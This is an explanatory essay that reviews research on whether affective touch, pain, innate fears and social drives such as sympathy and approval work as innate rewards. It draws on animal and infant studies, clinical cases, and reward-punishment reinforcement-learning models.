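Stroking a rat activates cells in its hypothalamus that make oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals within the brain. *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats* found that rats came to like a human hand that tickled them, but lost this preference when researchers silenced oxytocin-sensitive cells in another part of the hypothalamus.

In humans, oxytocin release depends on more than the stroke itself. *Human endogenous oxytocin and its neural correlates show adaptive responses* reports a study of 42 women who had been with their male partners for at least a year. Each woman lay in a brain scanner while either her partner or a man she had just met stroked her arm and palm. About half an hour later the other man did the same. The researchers took blood samples throughout.

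When the partner touched the women first, their oxytocin rose. When the stranger then touched them, it dipped below its starting level and later rose above it. When the stranger went first, oxytocin stayed near its starting level, and the partner's touch afterwards did not produce a similar rise. The women also had more cortisol, a stress hormone, when the stranger went first.

These results rule out the idea that each stroke releases a fixed amount of oxytocin, but they are weaker evidence about whether it matters which skin is stroked. The researchers found no sign that oxytocin was linked specifically to brain responses to touch on the arm, which has many more C-tactile afferents than the palm. But only 27 women had complete oxytocin data, and oxytocin levels in the blood may not match those in the brain. Every visit included stroking, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of touch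 from the effect of having that man in the room.

Giving people oxytocin has mixed effects on how pleasant they find touch. Ellingsen and colleagues describe one experiment in which a nasal dose did not make touch more pleasant. In another, it increased heterosexual men's enjoyment of a caress when they thought a woman was touching them, but not when they thought a man was.

The effects of opioids seem to depend on why an animal wants contact. Drugs that increase opioid signalling make monkeys and infant rodents seek less touch, but make adolescent and adult rodents seek more. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that the animals' state explains the difference. Most of these experiments began by separating the animal from its companions. This distresses an infant, which wants contact for relief, so an opioid that eases the distress gives it less reason to seek its mother. An older rodent is calmer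 and wants to play or explore, and the drug increases that motivation.

In 2020 Sebastian Korb and colleagues studied opioids and dopamine in 131 volunteers, who could squeeze a device to improve their chance of getting a caress or a sweet drink they liked. Blocking either dopamine or opioid receptors made them squeeze less hard, though mainly for the drink. Only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions when they received a reward they liked. Neither drug changed how much they said they wanted or liked the rewards. The experiment shows that adults will make an effort to get a caress, but they could have learned to like caresses over many years.

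### Infants' responses to stroking

If the reward is innate, infants should respond to stroking before they have had much chance to learn its value. In 2014 Merle Fairhurst and colleagues brushed nine-month-olds' arms at 0.3, 3 and 30 cm/s. At 3 cm/s, the infants' hearts slowed the most and they looked at the brush the most. Stroking at a similar speed can also reduce infants' responses to pain.

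An infant's heart rate can slow because she is calm or because she is paying attention. By nine months she has also had plenty of time to associate caresses with care. In a 2019 study, infants' heart rates responded differently to slow stroking by a parent than by a stranger, so who is stroking seems to matter from early in life.

Brain responses to stroking appear earlier. Jetro Tuulari and colleagues brushed the legs of sleeping babies in their first weeks of life and found activity in the insula, a region that also responds to stroking in adults. But Laura Pirazzoli and colleagues found that the brains of five-month-olds responded similarly to strokes from a human hand and from a cold metal spoon. These studies are early evidence that infants detect stroking, but they don't show that infants find it rewarding.

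To test whether touch is rewarding, Martha Peláez-Nogueras and colleagues taught infants of about one to four months that looking at an adult's face would produce a response. In some sessions the adult smiled and cooed, and in others she also rubbed the infant's legs and feet. The infants looked at her more, smiled more and cried less when the response included touch. This is better evidence of reward than a change in heart rate, because the infants did more of something that brought touch. But they had already been held during feeding for weeks, so they may have learned to find touch rewarding.

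### Cloth and wire mothers

Psychologists who followed Hull could explain an infant's love of contact by her hunger. On this account, she learns to find contact rewarding because her mother's touch regularly comes with milk. In 1958 Harry Harlow, whose monkeys had solved puzzles without food rewards, published an experiment that separated contact from milk.

Harlow took newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each one two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were warm. For half the monkeys only the cloth mother gave milk, and for the other half only the wire mother did. Both groups spent most of their time on the cloth mother, and the monkeys that drank from the wire mother soon went back to the cloth one. If contact had become rewarding because of milk, these monkeys should have preferred the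 wire mother.

The monkeys would also work to see the cloth mother. In a box like the one Butler used, they opened the window about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another monkey. They opened it no more often for the wire mother than for an empty room.

The experiment is strong evidence that the appeal of soft contact doesn't come from milk, but it doesn't show that C-tactile afferents are responsible. A cloth mother can't stroke an infant, and the infants may have preferred terry cloth because it is easier to cling to than wire.

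Later experiments by Harlow and Stephen Suomi showed that warmth and food matter too. For about the first two weeks of life, monkeys preferred a heated wire mother to an unheated cloth one. When both mothers were cloth, young monkeys preferred the one that gave milk. Company was also important. Monkeys raised with only artificial mothers later behaved very abnormally with other monkeys.

### The effects of going without touch

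If people have an innate drive for touch, going without it should harm them. Babies who get little touch often do badly, but they usually lack other kinds of care too.

Skin-to-skin care, in which a parent holds a small newborn against a bare chest, saves lives. A trial coordinated by the World Health Organization and reported in 2021 followed 3,211 low-weight newborns in Africa and India. Among those who began skin-to-skin care soon after birth, 12.0% died within 28 days, compared with 15.7% of those who began it only once they were stable. But the parent's chest also keeps a baby warm, brings her close to breast milk and makes illness easier to notice, so the difference may not be due to touch itself.

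Massage studies separate the effects of touch and feeding better. In 1986 Tiffany Field and colleagues massaged premature babies for 45 minutes a day over ten days. The massaged babies gained 47% more weight per day than the others, although they drank about the same amount of milk. Field later found that moderate pressure worked better than light stroking, which suggests that C-tactile afferents are not the main cause of the weight gain. Independent reviewers judged the evidence from massage trials weak, partly because researchers may have reported results selectively.

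Researchers can control more of the conditions in experiments on rats. Saul Schanberg, Cynthia Kuhn and colleagues found that growth hormone fell in rat pups separated from their mothers, even when the pups were warm. Firm strokes with a wet brush, which resemble a mother's licking, raised it again. Touch itself can therefore affect growth, at least in rats, but a young animal can need touch to grow without finding it rewarding.

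The evidence from orphanages is much harder to interpret. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions either to foster families or to continued institutional care. At four and a half, those assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others. The foster families held the children more, but they also talked to them, played with them and stayed with them from day to day. The trial shows that institutions harm children, but not how much of the harm comes from a lack of touch.

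### When the same stroke repels

Ellingsen and colleagues describe two experiments in which heterosexual men were caressed by someone they could not see. The men found the strokes pleasant when they believed a woman was stroking them and unpleasant when they believed it was a man. In fact, the same woman delivered every stroke, without knowing what the men believed. The belief even affected activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, one of the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from the skin.

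The setting can affect how pleasant a touch feels even when it gives no information about who is touching. People find a stroke more pleasant while looking at a photograph of a smiling face, and less pleasant while smelling something disgusting, although they know that neither has anything to do with the stroke. There are also lasting differences between people. Papantoniou, Vityk and Tzanoulinou (2026) point out in *Social stress and affiliative touch* that autistic people may find touch unpleasant.

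Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether any kind of touch is pleasant in itself. A defender of innate reward can reply that context often changes how rewarding something is. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, for example, a drink is worth less to an animal that is hardly thirsty, but this doesn't mean animals have to learn to like water. Similarly, a caress could be innately rewarding even when fear or disgust outweighs the reward.

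This reply is too easy if nothing limits how context can change the reward. With Keramati and Gutkin's rule, an experimenter can measure an animal's water level and then predict how rewarding a drink will be. No comparable rule predicts when a caress will be pleasant, so a theorist could explain any result afterwards by adjusting how much disgust counted.

The reply becomes testable if we separate the effect of the stroke from the effect of the setting. Suppose the reward is

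R = gs + b

where s is the signal from the skin, b is what the person and setting contribute, and g is how strongly the setting lets the skin signal through. Let s be 2 for a slow stroke and 0.5 for a fast one. With someone the man trusts, g might be 1 and b might be 0, so the slow stroke is worth 2 and the fast one 0.5. With someone who disgusts him, b might be −5. If g is still 1, the slow stroke is worth −3 and the fast one −4.5. He dislikes both, but dislikes the slow one less.

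If context only modulates an innate reward, g should stay positive or fall to zero, so a slow stroke should never be worse than a fast one from the same person. If people dislike slow strokes more than fast ones whenever they distrust the person stroking them, then context decides whether the skin signal is good or bad, and there is little reason to call it innately rewarding. The caress experiments don't test this prediction because they varied people's beliefs about who was stroking them but not the speed.

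Injury can reverse the usual preference for slow strokes over fast ones. Ellingsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which heat and capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, made a patch of skin tender. On the skin next to it, strokes at 3 cm/s felt worse than strokes at 30 cm/s. This could still fit with an innate reward if the injury changed the signal from the skin, or if a built-in rule protects wounds. However, in *Neuropathic Pain Driven Loss in the Appetitive Value of Affective Touch*, Zain, Bennett and colleagues found that mice with a nerve injury no longer sought stimulation of their Mrgprb4 neurons, whereas mice with capsaicin in their paws still did.

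If people born without C-tactile afferents enjoyed and sought caresses as much as anyone else, these fibres could not be the main source of the reward. India Morrison and colleagues came close to testing this in 2011 by studying people in northern Sweden who had inherited a shortage of C fibres. These participants found slow strokes less pleasant than other people did, and their ratings did not peak at the usual speeds. This supports the C-tactile account, although they also feel less pain, and a lifetime of injuries might have changed how they experience touch.

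## Pain and the protection of the body

Pain is probably the clearest case of an innate punishment. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) lists it with food and water among the things that motivate virtually everyone without earlier learning, although its strength varies between people and with experience. But "pain" can refer to several processes, and some of them work without any reward signal.

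### Detecting, withdrawing, feeling and learning

When a girl touches a hot stove, nerve endings called nociceptors detect the heat and send a signal to her spinal cord. Physiologists call this detection of damage, or of something about to cause it, nociception. Her spinal cord sends a command straight back to her arm, and she pulls her hand away. This withdrawal reflex needs neither a reward signal nor a feeling. A man whose spinal cord is completely severed may still pull back his foot when a doctor pricks it, although he feels nothing there.

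Felt pain has a sensory part, which includes where it is and how sharp it is, and an unpleasant part. In principle, a person could feel both and learn nothing from them.

A child who burns her hand on a stove keeps her hands away from it the next day. To learn this from the burn, her brain needs a signal that marks the burn as bad. If her father had warned her about the stove, she could have avoided it without touching it, but only if she already wanted to avoid burns.

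In *Pain*, Seymour says this learning is the main benefit of the pain system, because it prevents burns for the rest of her life, while the reflex only makes one burn less severe. In his model, pain is the internal signal that drives learning, and it differs from nociception much as reward differs from the banana. He leaves open whether this signal is the pain people consciously feel, but he argues that conscious pain must affect at least their deliberate choices, because they avoid it when they can.

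### Punishment and relief

In the temporal-difference rule, a painful event is a negative reward, and the prediction of pain spreads back to earlier warning signs as value does. In 2004 Seymour and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of pictures that predicted a strong or a weak shock. Activity in the striatum followed the rule's prediction errors.

Animals can also learn from relief. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts a shock worth −1, so the value of the tone is −1. It then jumps over a barrier and avoids the shock. If the far side has a value of zero, the prediction error is 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1, the same as for an unexpected reward of 1. The rat can therefore learn to jump even though it received no reward.

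In 2012 Edita Navratilova and colleagues found that rats with a wound came to prefer a place where the researchers had numbed the wound. The numbing also released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Uninjured rats given the same drug showed neither effect, so the injured rats found the relief rewarding, not the drug itself.

An animal that always avoids a danger cannot find out that the danger has passed. In 1953 Richard Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to jump a barrier to avoid a severe shock, and some dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the shocks had stopped. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* gives the example of a patient who discovers, some weeks after knee surgery, that bending the knee no longer hurts. She would not learn this if she always avoided bending it. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) describes a hypothesis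 that a lack of such evidence helps turn some injuries into chronic pain.

Innate responses to pain can also conflict with what a person has learned. They start within a few hundred milliseconds and can overwhelm whatever else she is doing. A man carrying a hot dish to the table knows that dropping it would ruin dinner, but his innate response is to let go. The circuits for letting go come very early in the pain pathway, so Seymour thinks the brain may be able to block them only by weakening the incoming signal, which also reduces the pain. This would explain why people often feel less pain while escaping danger or pursuing something important.

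In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar conflict in 28 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. On each of 240 trials, a participant either touched a virtual jellyfish or drew back from it, and could get a painful shock. With some jellyfish, touching was the safer choice, so a built-in tendency to withdraw would cause mistakes. With others, the choice didn't affect the chance of a shock until halfway through the trials.

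The participants received about 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected by chance. Simple measures of their choices and reaction times gave no significant evidence of a tendency to withdraw, but the best-fitting model included a withdrawal tendency that weakened as the outcomes became more predictable. This is modest support for such a tendency, partly because the outcomes always became more predictable in the second half, when participants had also had more practice.

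### Learning about reward and punishment separately

Most reinforcement-learning programs combine rewards and punishments into one number. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, proposed an algorithm called MaxPain that learns about them separately. In the notation of Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, the reward R first splits into two parts:

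r⁺ = max(R, 0) and r⁻ = min(R, 0)

The agent then keeps two estimates for each action a in each situation s:

Q⁺(s, a) ← Q⁺(s, a) + α[r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a)]

Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α[r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a)]

The maximum and minimum are over the actions a′ available in the next situation s′. Q⁺ therefore estimates the most reward that could follow, and Q⁻ estimates the worst punishment. The agent chooses between actions by comparing their values of wQ⁺ + (1 − w)Q⁻, where w is the weight it gives to reward.

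Suppose a toddler wants a biscuit that gives a reward of 1. The short way goes past a hot stove, where she can either reach for the biscuit or touch the stove, and touching it gives a reward of −2. The long way takes one more step but keeps a table between her and the stove. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. A learner that adds rewards and punishments, and assumes it will take the best action later, values the short way at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the long way at 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so it goes past the stove.

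With separate estimates, Q⁺ is still 0.9 for the short way and 0.81 for the long way. But Q⁻ is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 for the short way and zero for the long way. With w at 0.5, the short way scores −0.45 and the long way about 0.41, so she takes the long way.

This is the better choice if she is clumsy. If she touches the stove one time in ten, the short way is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.63, which is less than 0.81. The first learner went wrong because it assumed she would make no mistakes.

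The extra caution comes from the minimum in Q⁻. Separate estimates alone would not produce it, because if both assumed the same future behaviour, they would add up to the ordinary estimate. If Q⁻ used a maximum, it would be zero next to the stove, because she could always reach for the biscuit, and no warning would spread back to the earlier choice. Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, found this problem in two simple simulated environments.

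Separate estimates of reward and harm also prevent later rewards from cancelling out a remembered danger. If a dog has bitten a boy but has also been fun to play with, a single total might come out at zero, the same as for a dog he has never met. With two estimates, he can enjoy playing with the dog and still be wary of a bite.

Too much caution also has drawbacks. Mahajan and colleagues simulated a program that crossed a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1, where each painful square gave −0.1. They gave the program an ordinary learning system and a separate fear system. With equal weight on both, it accumulated less pain but needed more steps. With 90% of the weight on fear, it did badly on both measures because it wandered without finding the goal. It did best when the weight on fear fell as the outcomes became more predictable. The researchers tuned the program for each grid, and they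 accept that a single system with a stronger response to punishment might behave similarly.

### Growing up without pain

*Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhydrosis* describes a five-year-old girl and her two-year-old brother who were born unable to feel pain. When their teeth came in, they chewed their fingers and bit off the tips of their tongues. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis* describes a three-year-old boy who hurt his toe while playing and did not complain. The toe became infected, and he lost it. *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment* (Yu, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who was treated for five painless leg fractures in two years.

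Some forms of congenital insensitivity to pain also cause intellectual disability, which could contribute to patients' injuries. But *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old of normal mental development who had lost a toe and part of a finger. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues studied six children from three families in Pakistan who could not feel pain because of mutations in a single gene, although they could feel touch, warmth and cold. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. The research began with another boy, who stuck knives through his arms for street audiences. He died after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could see him.

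It is unclear from the case reports how much of the harm comes from a failure to learn. These children lack the normal signal from the nociceptors, so they have neither the withdrawal reflex nor the feeling of pain, and they can't learn from that feeling. They can still see blood and hear their parents' alarm, but these evidently don't replace pain. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many of the wounds to curiosity, which pain would normally restrain.

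The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a replacement for pain for patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet, often because of leprosy. He gave them pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light, but they often ignored the warnings. He then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that still had feeling, but patients switched the device off when they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. A warning signal seems to protect people only if they care about it and cannot easily turn it off.

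### Pain without distress

People with pain asymbolia can still feel pain, but it does not bother them. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who developed the condition after brain damage that included the insula. They could feel pinpricks and recognise them as painful, but they did not pull away or become upset, and some smiled. They also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

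The sensation of pain alone is therefore not enough to punish, at least in these patients. Less extreme cases support this. Seymour notes that opioid drugs, and an operation called cingulotomy, can make pain bother people less while leaving them able to tell how strong it is.

The patients also failed to react when a doctor made a threatening but painless gesture. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that they had lost the general concern for their bodies that normally makes pain matter. If he is right, people may have a drive for bodily integrity that is broader than a dislike of pain. Vlaeyen and Crombez (2020), in *Behavioral Conceptualization and Treatment of Chronic Pain*, similarly describe pain as a hardwired signal that motivates people to restore the body's integrity.

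But people may fear a gesture because they have learned that a blow hurts, so ignoring it is weak evidence of a second drive. The children who bit off parts of their tongues are evidence against a strong second drive, because seeing their injuries did not stop them, even though their brains were not damaged like those of the asymbolia patients. Perhaps people need to feel pain to develop concern for their bodies.

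### Newborns and pain

Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they doubted that newborns felt pain. *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* compared how the brains of newborns and adults responded to a sharp poke on the foot. Of the 20 regions that became active in adults, 18 also became active in newborns. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which help adults learn how good or bad things are. The newborns pulled their legs away at every intensity of poke, whereas the adults never did.

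*The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour* (Hartley, Goksan and colleagues, 2015) tested 30 full-term newborns with pokes of different strengths. Stronger pokes produced more brain activity and a stronger reflex, and the two responses were moderately correlated (r = 0.53). *Changing Balance of Spinal Cord Excitability and Nociceptive Brain Activity* studied 40 babies at 28 to 42 weeks' gestation. As the brain response to painful stimuli matured, the reflex became more refined, perhaps because the brain was gaining control over the spinal cord.

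These results make it very likely that detecting and withdrawing from painful stimuli are innate. They are weaker evidence that newborns suffer, since most of the brain regions that respond to pain also respond to other things. They are even weaker evidence that pain acts as a punishment, because the experiments on smell showed that very young rats can come to prefer a smell paired with a shock.

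In 2002 Anna Taddio and colleagues found better evidence that newborns learn from pain. Babies of mothers with diabetes had needed repeated heel pricks in their first day or so to check their blood sugar. When a nurse later cleaned their skin before taking blood, they grimaced more than other babies, although the cleaning did not hurt. They had apparently learned that the cleaning came before pain. The study did not test whether they would learn an arbitrary action to avoid pain.

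### Innate fears

Babies respond to some threats before being hurt by them. In 1971 William Ball and Edward Tronick showed infants aged two to eleven weeks a shadow that grew as if an object were about to hit them. The infants moved their heads back and raised their arms, but not when the object seemed set to miss. Albert Yonas and colleagues later objected that the infants might have tipped their heads back to follow the rising top edge of the shadow. Blinking is harder to explain that way, and José Náñez found in 1988 that infants of three to six weeks blinked more at an approaching shape than at a retreating one. Blinking protects the eyes, but like withdrawal it can be a reflex that needs no reward signal.

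The evidence for an innate fear of snakes and spiders is weaker. In 2017 Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of snakes and spiders than of fish and flowers. The widening may reflect arousal rather than fear. Vanessa LoBue and colleagues let young children play in a room with toys and live animals in tanks, and the children showed plenty of interest in the snake and the spider.

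Babies may instead be prepared to learn these fears. In 2009 Judy DeLoache and LoBue showed infants films of snakes and other animals while playing a frightened or a happy voice. The infants looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, but the voice did not affect how long they looked at the other animals. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka found a similar bias in rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory. The monkeys became afraid of toy snakes after watching films of another monkey reacting to snakes with fear. When the researchers edited the films so that the other monkey seemed to fear flowers, the viewers did not become afraid of them. An innate bias in what an animal learns to fear is different from an innate punishment for seeing a snake.

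Suffocation seems to trigger fear more directly. A woman known as S.M., who has damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, shows almost no fear of snakes, spiders or people who threaten her. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other patients with similar damage to breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. So the brain must have more than one way of producing fear.

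These separate responses also leave gaps that a general drive to survive would not. People often fail to notice a lack of oxygen, and they have no innate aversion to carbon monoxide or radiation, so they have to learn that these are dangerous.

### Is the fear of death learned?

Some AI alignment researchers have argued that people mostly learn to avoid death. On this view, babies are born without a concept of death but with a general drive for empowerment, the ability to influence what they will later observe. Once they understand death, they see that it would end this ability, so they want to avoid it. A critic accepted that the fear of death may be mostly learned, but insisted that people have an innate drive to avoid bodily injury, because injuries hurt.

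The fear of death plausibly comes largely from other wants. In a 1984 review, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent concluded that most children understand by about seven that death is permanent, happens to everyone and ends all the body's functions. Toddlers avoid hot stoves years earlier, so fear of death cannot be the reason.

The argument does not require a drive for empowerment, because almost any long-term goal gives a person a reason to stay alive. A father who wants to see his daughter grow up has such a reason even if he doesn't care about influence for its own sake.

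Such reasons may not fully explain the fear of death. Some people panic at the thought of death even when they are not thinking about anything they would miss. In Byrnes's theory, thoughts can come to trigger innate reactions, so the thought of dying might set off the panic that normally comes with suffocation. People would learn the concept of death and its link to panic, but the panic itself would be innate. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

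### Pain that people seek

People sometimes seek out pain, which is strange if pain is an innate punishment. Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied chilli eating in a Mexican village around 1980. Young children disliked the burn, but most came to like it during childhood as they ate chilli with their families.

Learning that chilli predicts good food is probably not enough to explain why people like its burn. Such learning can change how animals respond to pain. Seymour describes an experiment from Ivan Pavlov's laboratory in which a painful stimulus regularly came before food, and the animals eventually stopped reacting to it defensively and responded as if food were coming. But the village's pigs and dogs ate leftovers containing chilli every day and did not come to prefer it.

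Rozin's explanation is that people enjoy the body's false warning of harm because they know they are safe. Many chilli eaters say they like the strongest burn they can stand. A theory of reward can account for this by giving the burn a value of, for example, −1 and the thrill +3, but it must also explain why the village's animals didn't get the thrill.

Context can make mild pain pleasant. In 2013 Siri Leknes and colleagues applied moderate heat to volunteers' arms. The volunteers found the heat unpleasant when the alternative was no pain or gentle warmth, but slightly pleasant when the alternative was much more intense heat. A signal based on prediction errors would behave this way. If a volunteer expects a reward of −3 and gets −1, the error is +2.

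Hard exercise may also become attractive because relief, pride or euphoria can follow the pain. In 2021 Michael Siebers and colleagues gave runners a drug that blocks opioid receptors, and the runners still felt euphoric after 45 minutes on a treadmill. This suggests that the euphoria does not depend on the brain's own opioids, though many people attribute it to them. The euphoria comes late enough that a new runner may give up before she learns to expect it.

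## Social drives and the length of the list

People may have innate social drives that make another person's happiness or approval rewarding without any learning. Such drives could explain why a woman lies awake because her friend has lost his job, or why a boy wears uncomfortable shoes that his classmates admire. Food, pain, touch and curiosity explain a lot of what a baby does, but they don't obviously explain these cases. Both could also be learned. The woman may have come to care about her friend because he has been good to her, and the boy may have learned that popular children get more of what they want.

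Anyone who proposes innate social drives has to explain how genes could build them. No sense organ detects that a friend is sad. A girl might learn it from a text message about someone she met last year. In Byrnes's two-part model of the brain, her cortex stores such knowledge as patterns of activity that genes cannot label in advance. One of these patterns somehow has to trigger the right innate reaction in her hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He points out that her reaction to hearing that a classmate finds her cute can depend greatly on which classmate it is, even though the messages consist of much the same kind of data.

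### From a friend's feelings to a reward

Byrnes proposes a circuit that could solve the problem. Suppose Mia sees her friend Leo crying over a broken toy. Simple detectors in her brainstem respond to his face and voice and turn on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person". Predictors that Byrnes calls thought assessors learn which of her thoughts usually accompany this signal, so it later also turns on when she thinks about Leo while he is away.

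Another predictor has learned from Mia's own feelings to respond to the activity in her cortex that usually occurs when she is upset. This activity normally reflects the state of her own body, but Byrnes suggests that noticing a person draws her attention away from her body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the part of her cortex that represents feelings comes to match the rest of her thoughts, which are about Leo. The predictor then responds much as it would if she were upset herself. Since the "person" signal is on, her hypothalamus can treat the distress as Leo's.

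The predictor has to stop learning during this moment. Otherwise it would gradually stop responding to thoughts about Leo's distress, because those thoughts repeatedly occur when Mia is not distressed herself.

Finally, the circuit turns Leo's apparent feelings into a reward for Mia. Byrnes thinks the reward depends on whether she sees Leo as a friend or an enemy, and on how aroused she is, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be

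R = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased Leo seems, f is positive if he is Mia's friend and negative if he is her enemy, and a is Mia's arousal. If p is −2 and both a and f are 1, Leo's distress gives her a reward of −2, so she has a reason to comfort him. If he were an enemy and f were −1, the same distress would give her a reward of +2, and she would enjoy it.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want approval. Eye contact activates it strongly, and when Leo looks Mia in the eye, he is usually thinking about her, so she gradually learns to want him to feel good about her in particular. *Social drives 1* calls the reward for a friend's happiness "sympathy reward" and the reward for a friend's good opinion "approval reward". In Byrnes's account, approval reward leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. Mia can also get a little of it by imagining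 how pleased Leo would be, even if he never finds out what she did.

Sympathy reward doesn't always lead to kindness. As *Social drives 1* points out, Mia could also end her discomfort by looking away, or by persuading herself that Leo is fine. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether people escape in such ways. They had 44 women watch an actor who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and then offered them the chance to take her place. Among the women who knew they could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, 91% of those who believed the victim was similar to themselves took her place, compared with 18% of those who believed she was different. So people who feel sympathy often help even when they could easily leave. Byrnes explains such cases partly by approval reward, because it is pleasant to imagine oneself as a compassionate person.

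### Evidence for the circuit

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the shift of attention, and much less sure of the sympathy circuit. He first published the idea online in 2024, and its latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a preprint.

The evidence for innate face detectors is good. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues showed moving, head-shaped patterns to 40 newborns who were typically nine minutes old. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a face than to follow a scrambled face or a blank shape. The detector seems to be crude, as one would expect from a simple brainstem circuit. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues found that newborns looked about as much at a scrambled face with most of its features in the upper half as at a real one. But a baby may turn towards a face automatically,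 so these experiments don't show that faces are rewarding.

In 2025 Ding Liu and colleagues found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is alone, and other cells that become active when it rejoins its companions. This suggests that company can be a need of its own, at least in mice. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats would free a trapped rat if they had lived with its strain, but not if the strain was unfamiliar. The result fits a circuit that treats friends and strangers differently. But Byrnes accepts that rats might help for a simpler reason, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat.

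Nobody has found the cells that would signal "I am thinking about a person", or the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. Researchers also haven't tested whether noticing a person briefly draws attention away from one's own body, as Byrnes's account requires. He suggests first locating the face detector and then studying each group of cells it connects to.

### Helpers and hinderers

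If concern for others is innate, babies might prefer people who help others over people who hinder them. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either character, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. When the object on the hill had no eyes and didn't seem to be trying to climb, infants showed no preference for the character that pushed it up.

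The study led to much research on infant morality, but Neuroscience News' *Study Challenges the Idea of Innate Morality* notes that attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. The project description for *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* lists one independent laboratory that had reproduced it and three teams that had not. One of these teams, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it up. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point up the hill, so infants might not have understood what it was trying to do.

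ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger test, in which 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants. Usable data came from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the test, 49.3% chose the helper. When the object on the hill was lifeless, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference in this test is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or does not exist.

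This is strong evidence against a preference as large as the one in the original study, where 26 of 28 infants chose the helper. It is weaker evidence about other tests, partly because the ManyBabies infants watched the events on a screen instead of a live puppet show. Even a reliable preference would not have shown that infants care about the climber, since they could like the look of a character that pushes things up.

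The evidence of concern for others is better in toddlers. In 2012 Robert Hepach and colleagues let two-year-olds watch an adult who needed help, and measured the children's arousal by the width of their pupils. Their pupils narrowed after the adult got help, whether from the child or from someone else, but stayed wider if nobody helped. The children therefore seemed to want the adult to get help, and not just the credit for helping. In the same year Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching, so approval matters too by that age. The children in both studies were old enough to have learned these motives, so the experiments do not show that either is innate.

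### Paying to spare a stranger

In 2014 Molly Crockett and colleagues measured how much adults dislike harming a stranger. They tested 80 pairs of volunteers who never met each other. One member of each pair repeatedly chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The chooser always received the money, but the shocks went to the chooser in some trials and to the stranger in others.

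On average, people gave up about 20p per shock to spare themselves and about 40p per shock to spare the stranger. Suppose a woman who would give up these same amounts is offered an extra £3 for ten extra shocks. She accepts if she will receive the shocks, because she would give up only £2 to avoid them, but refuses if the stranger will receive them, because she would give up £4 to prevent that.

A reward function can represent these choices by giving a stranger's shock twice the weight of one's own. Sympathy reward doesn't easily explain this weighting, because we would expect a faint sense of someone else's pain to matter less than real pain. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people are cautious because they are unsure how much a shock hurts someone else, and that they don't want to be responsible for harm. Approval reward might explain the second motive, since even a private choice can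 make a person imagine being blamed. In a 2017 brain-imaging study, Crockett and colleagues found that the striatum responded less to money people earned by hurting someone else than to money they earned by hurting themselves.

People don't always put strangers first, however. In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people who could keep money by letting someone else be shocked kept much more of it when the money and shocks were real than when they were imaginary.

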